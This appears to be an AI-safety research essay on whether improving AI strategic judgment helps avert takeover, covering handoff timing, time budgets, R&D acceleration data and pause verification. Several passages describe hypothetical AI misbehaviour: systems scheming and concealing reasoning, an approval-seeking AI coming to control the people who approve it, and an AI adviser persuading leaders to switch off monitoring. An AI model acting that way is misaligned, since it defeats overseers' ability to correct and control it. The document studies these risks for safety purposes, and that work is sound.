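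The carry-over probably grows as systems get better at concealment, because judgment is then the skill they lack more. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong post suggests improving conceptual reasoning soon, while models still reason in readable text and can't do enough hidden thinking to scheme successfully. The commenter also worries that this would bring takeover-capable systems closer, and is undecided about whether to do it.

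### Where the argument fails

#### Nobody hands off

The LessWrong post concedes that improving AI systems' conceptual reasoning looks like a worse idea if companies never hand off to them. Human checking would then limit how much the systems get done, so better reasoning might mainly make scheming more dangerous.

This case matters for strategic advice because people who take advice still make the decision, but the post is probably too pessimistic about it. Human checking limits how much work a company can use, but a company deciding whether to delay a successor needs only one good answer. It has time to read 20 pages closely, and better judgment would improve those pages even if nobody handed anything over. The company might still not benefit, because its leaders might be unable to tell the better memo from the worse one. Better judgment is therefore most useful where it leads to facts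 and arguments that people can check for themselves.

#### The company stops on a date

A company may plan to train until a certain date and release whatever it has, as in the last row of the table. Its systems are then better strategists and better schemers than they would have been, and it has gained no extra time for testing. This seems at least as likely as stopping when judgment is good enough, because most companies have investors and launch schedules. A company that wants that extra time could commit in advance to stop training at a certain test score, and let outsiders see the results.

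#### The developer is irresponsible

The model assumes that the leading company wants to reduce the danger and is willing to slow down. Redwood Research gives an example of leaders who are unwilling. They might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk after an agreement with other developers. If the 30% applies whenever they succeed, they are accepting a 27% chance of takeover to keep control of the project. A better adviser would probably tell them to take the agreement, and they would ignore the advice or ask for help going faster.

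Better training methods can also spread. If outsiders publish tests and data for improving judgment, a careless company can use them to improve its systems' choice of experiments, which would shorten everybody's lead time. Researchers can reduce this risk by limiting access to the material, as Cooper and colleagues do by asking people to apply for their main dataset. Somebody might also steal the improved model.

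#### People want to seize power

An AI's skill at forecasting, planning and anticipating opponents would help the head of a company or government seize power illegally, much as it would help a misaligned system. Close oversight offers little protection against this, because the people attempting the coup may be the overseers. Training a system to accept human correction could make matters worse if those people are the ones correcting it. This is a strong reason not to give a few leaders exclusive control of the best AI advisers, though wider access also makes theft and misuse harder to prevent.

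#### Better reasoning brings out the misalignment

A system may behave well because it hasn't worked out what its aims imply. Suppose training has taught it to seek approval. While it reasons poorly, it gets approval by doing good work. Once it reasons better, it may realise that it could get approval more reliably by controlling the people who give it.

Tests for scheming would not have revealed this beforehand, because the system had nothing to hide. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argues that, in such cases, developers should want as little conceptual reasoning as possible at any given level of general capability. The model implies the opposite, and nobody knows which case applies to present systems. A company that improves a system's judgment should at least repeat all its safety tests afterwards, as it would for a new system.

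The model could also be wrong in the other direction. It assumes that larger AI systems are more likely to scheme, but they may also learn from fewer examples. Developers could then train them on a small number of carefully graded tasks, with fewer grading mistakes for them to exploit. If so, a company would have less reason to hand off to the smallest system that can do the job.

In the model, a takeover after one month is also no worse than one after six, although a later takeover would leave more time for the rival to stumble, for governments to act or for the companies to reach an agreement. The post's author thinks Greenblatt's conclusions are broadly correct but doubts that anyone should choose a strategy by reasoning through such a network of uncertain assumptions.

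### Four ways to proceed

#### Train for general capability

A company could keep building more capable systems until one of them is a good enough strategist. The steady rise in conceptual reasoning scores and the strategic skill of general models in the nuclear simulations both support this approach. But it increases hacking and concealment along with judgment, and the TASTE results give reason to doubt that judgment will keep up. Redwood Research considers building systems so capable that they overcome their weaknesses, but thinks this may take too long and would increase other risks. Building more capable systems is the least promising of the four options for getting safe advice.

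#### Train judgment in particular

Greenblatt suggests starting with tasks that demand good judgment but are easy to score, such as forecasting, some kinds of research judgment, and decisions in games where the players don't fully understand how the game works. Developers could then test which of these tasks improve the judgment they want and expand those. They could also run an experiment that would be impossible with people, in which they give copies of an AI system different habits of reasoning, hide recent events from them, and see which habits best predict those events.

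For tasks with no score, developers would have to train systems on human opinions, including mistaken ones. Greenblatt proposes training systems with deliberately weak supervision and then checking them with stronger supervision, to measure how much of the improvement was real. Developers could also test systems by asking them to reproduce organisations' unpublished research, which the systems couldn't have seen in training.

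Commercial pressure alone probably won't produce this kind of judgment, because customers can't easily assess it. Outsiders could therefore make more of a difference here than in coding. Redwood Research expects companies to solve a reasonable fraction of the problem anyway, because many profitable tasks are also somewhat hard to check.

The evidence that narrow training can work is that conceptual reasoning is only loosely related to general capability. No experiment has yet shown that such training improves real strategic advice, or how much of the gain carries over to scheming. Greenblatt expects substantial carry-over between different kinds of training by the time systems are capable enough for a handoff. This would help judgment carry over from forecasting to strategy, but it might also make systems better at scheming.

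#### Build tools that help people think

Developers can also work on the tools around the model. In Forethought's designs, much of the benefit comes from how the tool frames questions and explains its answers, which might include warnings about subjects on which it has a poor record. None of this requires the underlying model to become a better strategist. But fine-tuning the model to forecast better would still train its judgment.

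The evidence is strongest for forecasting tools, because AI systems already forecast well and developers can score their forecasts. Forethought proposes testing scenario tools on historical situations, but admits that these tests wouldn't fully show whether the scenarios capture what drives events. It expects the main users to be governments and companies, where someone will have to risk their reputation to adopt a tool. Developers should therefore start building a track record before the tools are good enough to be in strong demand.

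Keeping a tool from acting removes some dangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists many techniques for limiting the autonomy, generality or intelligence of systems that perform safety-critical functions, but notes that they aren't always reliable or competitive in practice. One of them, machine unlearning, suppresses a model's abilities in chosen high-risk areas but also prevents some beneficial uses of those abilities. A company could sensibly use it to remove hacking skills from an adviser on diplomacy, but could hardly remove the ability to predict how people will react, because the adviser needs it to give useful advice.

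Even a tool that works well may weaken the people who use it. A practitioner of scenario planning, commenting on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, observes that the main benefit often comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. The UK civil service trains many officials in scenario planning and similar methods. If they get four finished options from a computer instead, they may lose the skill, and the options may leave out things only the officials know. Overseers could reduce this danger by writing their own scenarios first, then using the tool to look for what they missed.

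Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but it says developers should revisit this judgment. People could use the tools to plan crimes or manipulate others. If using more computing power always improves foresight, the richest users will also gain an advantage over everyone else.

#### Leave it alone

If strategic competence will rise anyway, researchers could work on alignment and defences instead. This would be the best choice if better reasoning revealed hidden misalignment, or if companies would never stop early enough to benefit from it. The main evidence against it is that AI systems already seem better at hacking and at coordinating with copies of themselves than at making judgments about safety. If that judgment is left to develop on its own, dangerous systems may arrive before good advice about them.

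Tools for forecasting and for examining evidence have the best support for now, because they can help people without a handoff and without assuming the model is aligned. Narrow training in judgment could help more, but whether it is worth the risk depends on how much it also improves the model's ability to scheme. A company could begin to measure this cheaply by taking two copies of a model too weak to be dangerous, training one on judgment and the other on ordinary tasks at the same cost, and comparing how much each improved at giving advice, recognising tests and hiding its reasoning. It would need to repeat the comparison with each new generation, because a result from weak models might not hold for stronger ones.

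## How to act on the advice while there is still time

Good advice helps only if people can act on it before AI systems can take over. A company or government first has to discover that the advice is good, then get it in a usable form, then carry it out, and AI systems keep improving during all three steps.

### A time budget

A simple formula shows how much time is left:

usable time = (capability gap ÷ pace of progress) − (time to recognise + time to elicit + time to act)

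The capability gap is how many months it would take, at today's pace, to progress from systems that can give good advice to systems that can take over. The pace is 1 if progress continues at its current speed and 2 if that speed doubles. Usable time is how long the recommended measures would be in place before takeover became possible.

Suppose the gap is nine months. Overseers take three months to realise that the newest systems give good strategic advice, two to get that advice on their own problem, and six to negotiate and carry out what it recommends. That makes 11 months, so they finish two months too late. If AI progress had been half as fast from the start, the gap would have lasted 18 months and they would have finished with seven months to spare. The table shows variations on these invented figures.

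| Situation | Gap lasts (months) | Delays (months) | Usable time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 9 | 11 | None: 2 too late |
| Half the pace from the start | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Half the pace from month 3 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Double the pace | 4.5 | 11 | None: 6.5 too late |
| Present pace, delays cut to 1, 1 and 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Double the pace, same shorter delays | 4.5 | 5 | None: half a month too late |

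A slowdown can't recover months that have already passed. If overseers wait until month 8 to halve the pace, the gap lasts ten months and they still finish late. If the AI's advice is to slow down, most of the benefit will be gone by the time they have recognised, obtained and acted on it.

Halving the pace of AI progress adds as many months as are left before AI is capable of taking over, so it helps much less if little time remains. Acting on the advice six months sooner gains six months in either case, and it requires less agreement. Forethought similarly argues that people can often speed up the development of tools on their own, while delaying a dangerous application may require consensus.

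Much of the preparation can start before good advisers exist. Overseers can use their own questions to score today's systems, so that they notice quickly when a new one does better. They can assemble the documents and software an adviser would need. They can also agree in advance how they will respond to particular findings, such as evidence that a safety test misses more than a certain share of planted defects.

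Nobody knows the size of the gap, and some delays could overlap. For example, a government can draft a law while its staff are still testing the adviser. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing plans than for predicting a date.

### How fast AI is progressing

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on pace. METR spent 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

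The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because the measured tasks mostly have clear answers, they may be a better guide to how fast systems are approaching the ability to take over, which requires a lot of hacking and programming, than to how fast strategic advice is improving.

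In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more research labour a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. If the two had contributed equally to progress and growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must now be improving three times as fast for the overall pace to have doubled. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes nine times the labour.

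Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12. In the example, overseers take six months to act. Researchers working ten times as fast would do five years of their former work in that time. Overall progress only doubles, though, so the time budget should use a factor of two.

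Google, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and people were still involved in the parts that AI was automating. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

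Both statements could be true, because the article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, even if the AI doesn't do much of the work. Overseers should still plan for the fastest developer rather than average the two companies' figures, because the time for getting advice ends when any developer's systems become able to take over.

OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This doesn't mean AI is progressing seven times as fast, because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise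 tasks and receive rewards. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

#### How long recognition takes

These studies also give a rough idea of the recognition delay. METR's judgment that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold appeared on 5 November. The delay of nearly four months was longer than the three months in the invented example, even though METR had extensive access and was looking specifically for signs that the threshold had been crossed.

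The acceleration of AI R&D surprised some of the best-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thought the acceleration had been obvious for some time. Recognising good strategic advice will probably take longer, because no benchmark score will show when AI starts giving it. Research skills are easier to score, but even they are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

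### The AI 2040 roadmap

The most detailed plan for using a short lead is the alignment roadmap that supplements *AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The scenario's main proposal is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The roadmap covers a worse situation, in which there is no agreement to do this and a fairly responsible company leads its rivals by one to 12 months. It is, by its own description, a very rough draft to be treated as internal research notes.

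They divide the company's path into four phases:

- **Preparation** lasts until AI roughly triples the speed of the labour that goes into AI research. Systems in this phase are too weak to pose a major existential risk directly, and too weak to transform safety work.
- **Mitigation and elicitation** follows. Scheming becomes a serious concern, and AI systems become very useful for safety work and for gaining time.
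- **The pause** uses up most of the company's lead, but leaves some for the AI systems that will take over the work.
- **After handoff**, AI systems manage the development of their successors and deal with the company's rivals.

If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is even roughly right, Anthropic has already left the preparation phase. A company in that position should now try to get useful strategic work out of its systems while guarding against them.

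#### Why pause at the minimum for handoff

By default, the company pauses when its systems have just enough general capability that a handoff would be workable if the company could align them and improve some specific skills.

The company would wait until then because more capable systems do more safety work per month. Suppose it can pause for six months. If its systems triple the speed of safety research, it gets 18 months of work, and if they speed it up tenfold, it gets five years. The plan depends on the company keeping control of its systems until that point, and it involves accepting some risk of losing control in return for more time when AI labour is most useful.

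Going further would gain little, because staff would have to understand the research well enough to know it was sound, and the systems would spend much of their time waiting for them. The systems would also be more dangerous if they were scheming, which is part of the case for early handoff too.

The roadmap gives three reasons to stop or slow down earlier:

- The company's methods of control might fail before its systems reach the minimum for handoff.
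- Its lead might be long enough for two pauses, though the authors think this is unlikely.
- Its security might be so poor that rivals advance mainly by stealing its models. Slowing down would then cost it almost nothing, because the rivals would slow down too.

The last case reverses the usual argument that waiting is too risky for a company. It also shows that strategic advice can depend on one factual question, which here is how much of the rival's progress comes from theft.

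#### Using AI labour to gain time

The roadmap proposes using AI systems to lengthen the lead as well as to use it. They could demonstrate dangerous capabilities, which might make governments more willing to accept the downsides of a delay. They could also design better ways to verify international agreements, or search for secret AI projects. The roadmap also considers weapons research, which could extend a country's lead but would be especially dangerous if the AI systems gained control of the weapons.

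The roadmap lists strategy and persuasion among the uses that would need safeguards. The third threat it lists, after corrupting future models and sabotaging safety work, is that AI systems might gain political influence. An AI adviser with enough influence over a company's leaders could persuade them to switch off the monitoring, so it wouldn't have to defeat it.

According to the roadmap, the most likely outcome of the plan is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, because a lead of a few months can't provide much safety. It also predicts that companies will behave much less sensibly than the plan recommends, increasing capability too fast and then handing off to AI without ever deciding to, as people become too slow to follow events. The roadmap is therefore best read as advice on how to make the most of a bad position, and as a reason to seek more time by agreement.

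### When people see the danger but can't coordinate

According to one reply to *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, many people already see the danger and lack only the power to coordinate. If that is right, an AI adviser that agreed with them would add little.

Recent events support this objection. Leading AI companies are still racing one another, even though some of their own leaders and employees have called for ways to manage the pace of AI development. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of these companies called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordinated pacing in September. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until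 they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

AI could still help by supplying the means to reach and keep an agreement, rather than another warning.

#### An adviser for both sides

Another commenter on the same post suggests that a reasonably intelligent and impartial system might find better cooperative strategies and recommend them to everybody. A neutral adviser could help two rivals who each suspect that the other's proposals are tricks, but neither would have much reason to trust a system built by the other. They could instead agree on the wording of a question, put it to models from several developers and consider only the proposals that most of the models support. This would reduce the risk of one company's bias shaping the result, though it wouldn't catch mistakes that the models share.

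Forethought adds that negotiations often fail because they involve too many parties, allow too little time, or depend on facts that nobody wants to reveal. AI systems could examine a huge range of possible agreements and estimate what different coalitions would think of each. They could also process confidential information without passing it on.

Suppose two companies each tell a neutral program their preferred length for a joint pause, and the program announces only the shorter one. If one says six months and the other says three, they pause for three. Neither can do better by lying, because the company that wants six months can't lengthen the pause by asking for more, and the company that wants three already has its first choice. Ordinary software can handle this case. AI would be useful when the deal also covers computing power, staff, inspections and exceptions, and the companies weigh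 these differently.

Experiments with AI mediation have been encouraging, but they tested easier cases than negotiations between rival companies. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to draft statements that groups of people in Britain could agree on, using each person's opinions and criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups' views often moved closer together. But the participants were discussing public policy and had nothing to lose by agreeing, while rival companies would have money and power at stake, and some would have a reason to mislead the mediator.

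#### What to limit and how to check

Companies that want to slow down have to agree on what to measure. Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss along with other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures and published the company's own figures, but warned that limiting loss has drawbacks. Lorica explains that companies could respond to such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the time to find better training methods.

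*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that such a limit would be good but not as good as other proposals, partly because companies could cheat. For instance, a company could presumably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would look worse than it was when tested on ordinary text. AI systems could help find measures that are harder to cheat on. This is a good task for an AI adviser because companies can check the measures it proposes by paying people to try to cheat on them.

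Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would make an acceleration in AI development harder to hide, provided outsiders could check them.

Governments would need stronger checks. Under the agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040*, each country would move its AI chips to licensed data centres that the other could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that *AI 2040* estimates 98.5% of existing chips would be found this way, but that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. That is longer than the nine-month gap in the time budget. Governments therefore have to start building the monitoring technology now rather than wait for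 an excellent AI adviser to recommend it.

Counting chips also has limits. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario worried that somebody might discover how to build superintelligence with modest hardware. If the American and Chinese governments both knew the method, each could use it secretly. Inspectors would then have to find projects that use few chips, and it's not clear that even very good AI inspectors could. Somebody would also have to decide whether an odd reading was an accounting error or a hidden project.

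The objection is therefore correct that most people don't need AI to tell them that racing is dangerous. It is weaker against AI that designs agreements and inspections, because the parties can test these before relying on them, although no adviser can make them willing to sign.

### Whether decision-makers gain from AI advice

Few experiments have measured how consulting an AI affects people's real decisions. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, which followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 business mentor for advice over WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide.

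On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. The model is now very old, and a better one might help everybody. Even so, if stronger owners gained more because they were better at choosing which suggestions to follow, a badly run ministry with an excellent adviser might still gain less than a well-run one with a mediocre adviser.

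Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Participants then either talked to colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and could revise their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse predictions than those who talked to colleagues. One share price over one month is a poor test of accuracy, but the increase in confidence is worrying because it doesn't depend on how the price moved.

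These experiments used older systems that were much worse at forecasting than today's best, and participants could use the advice however they liked. The results are a reason to test the whole process of taking advice, including how people question the adviser and when they record their own views, before relying on it for a large decision.

Governments already use AI advice informally. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. Albania went further that September, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement. Neither case shows whether AI improved decisions, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

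### How advice can make decisions worse

Some of the ways in which advice can fail have little to do with how capable the adviser is.

#### Playing down the risk

A developer might train its models to underrate the dangers of its own plans, as one commenter on Dai's proposal feared. It could do so subtly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

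The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have told readers more. A model that learned from many statements like this could develop the same habit without anybody intending it. Overseers can look for such bias by giving an adviser the same description of a risky plan twice, attributed once to the adviser's own developer and once to a rival. If it rates the rival's plan as riskier, they should discount its reassurances.

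#### Using the advice as cover

Leaders who have already decided can keep asking until they get the answer they want. If each of five independent advisers has a 30% chance of recommending that a company go ahead, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will. The leaders can then show that recommendation to their board or a regulator and leave out the rest. This is even easier when a single model can give many different answers to slightly different versions of a question.

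A company can prevent most of this by writing down the question and choosing the models before it asks, then keeping every answer where the board and outside assessors can read it. It should also name the person responsible for the decision, because a leader who can blame the AI has less reason to examine its advice.

#### Losing the skill to judge

People who rely on AI may get worse at doing the work themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

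The doctors could at least measure their performance within months, but officials who stopped making their own strategic assessments might not notice any decline for years. Overseers can slow the decline by regularly making some decisions without AI. This takes time, which the time budget may not allow, so it makes sense to practice on small decisions, where a delay does little harm, to keep the skill for large ones.

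### Who makes the decision

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies disagreed publicly about human control. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

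Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

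All the leaders who spoke publicly said they wanted people to stay in control, so we can learn little from their statements about what their companies would do under pressure. Amodei's distinction makes sense for driving, where people choose the destination and can judge the result, but it is harder to apply to strategy. A system that decides which safety project gets computing power next is completing a task, but after a thousand such choices it has largely set the company's direction.

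The time budget adds to the pressure, because acting took six of the 11 months in the invented example, and the easiest way to shorten that is to stop waiting for people to approve each step. A company would find it hard to keep requiring approval if a rival had already stopped.

Deciding in advance saves some of the same time without giving up control. A board could agree today that the company will delay its next model by three months if a specified safety test fails, and a government could pass a law that takes effect when independent assessors report a specified capability. An AI system could help draft these rules and look for loopholes while people still have time to argue about them. If the test fails, the company can then act without negotiating for six months or trusting an AI's judgment on the spot.
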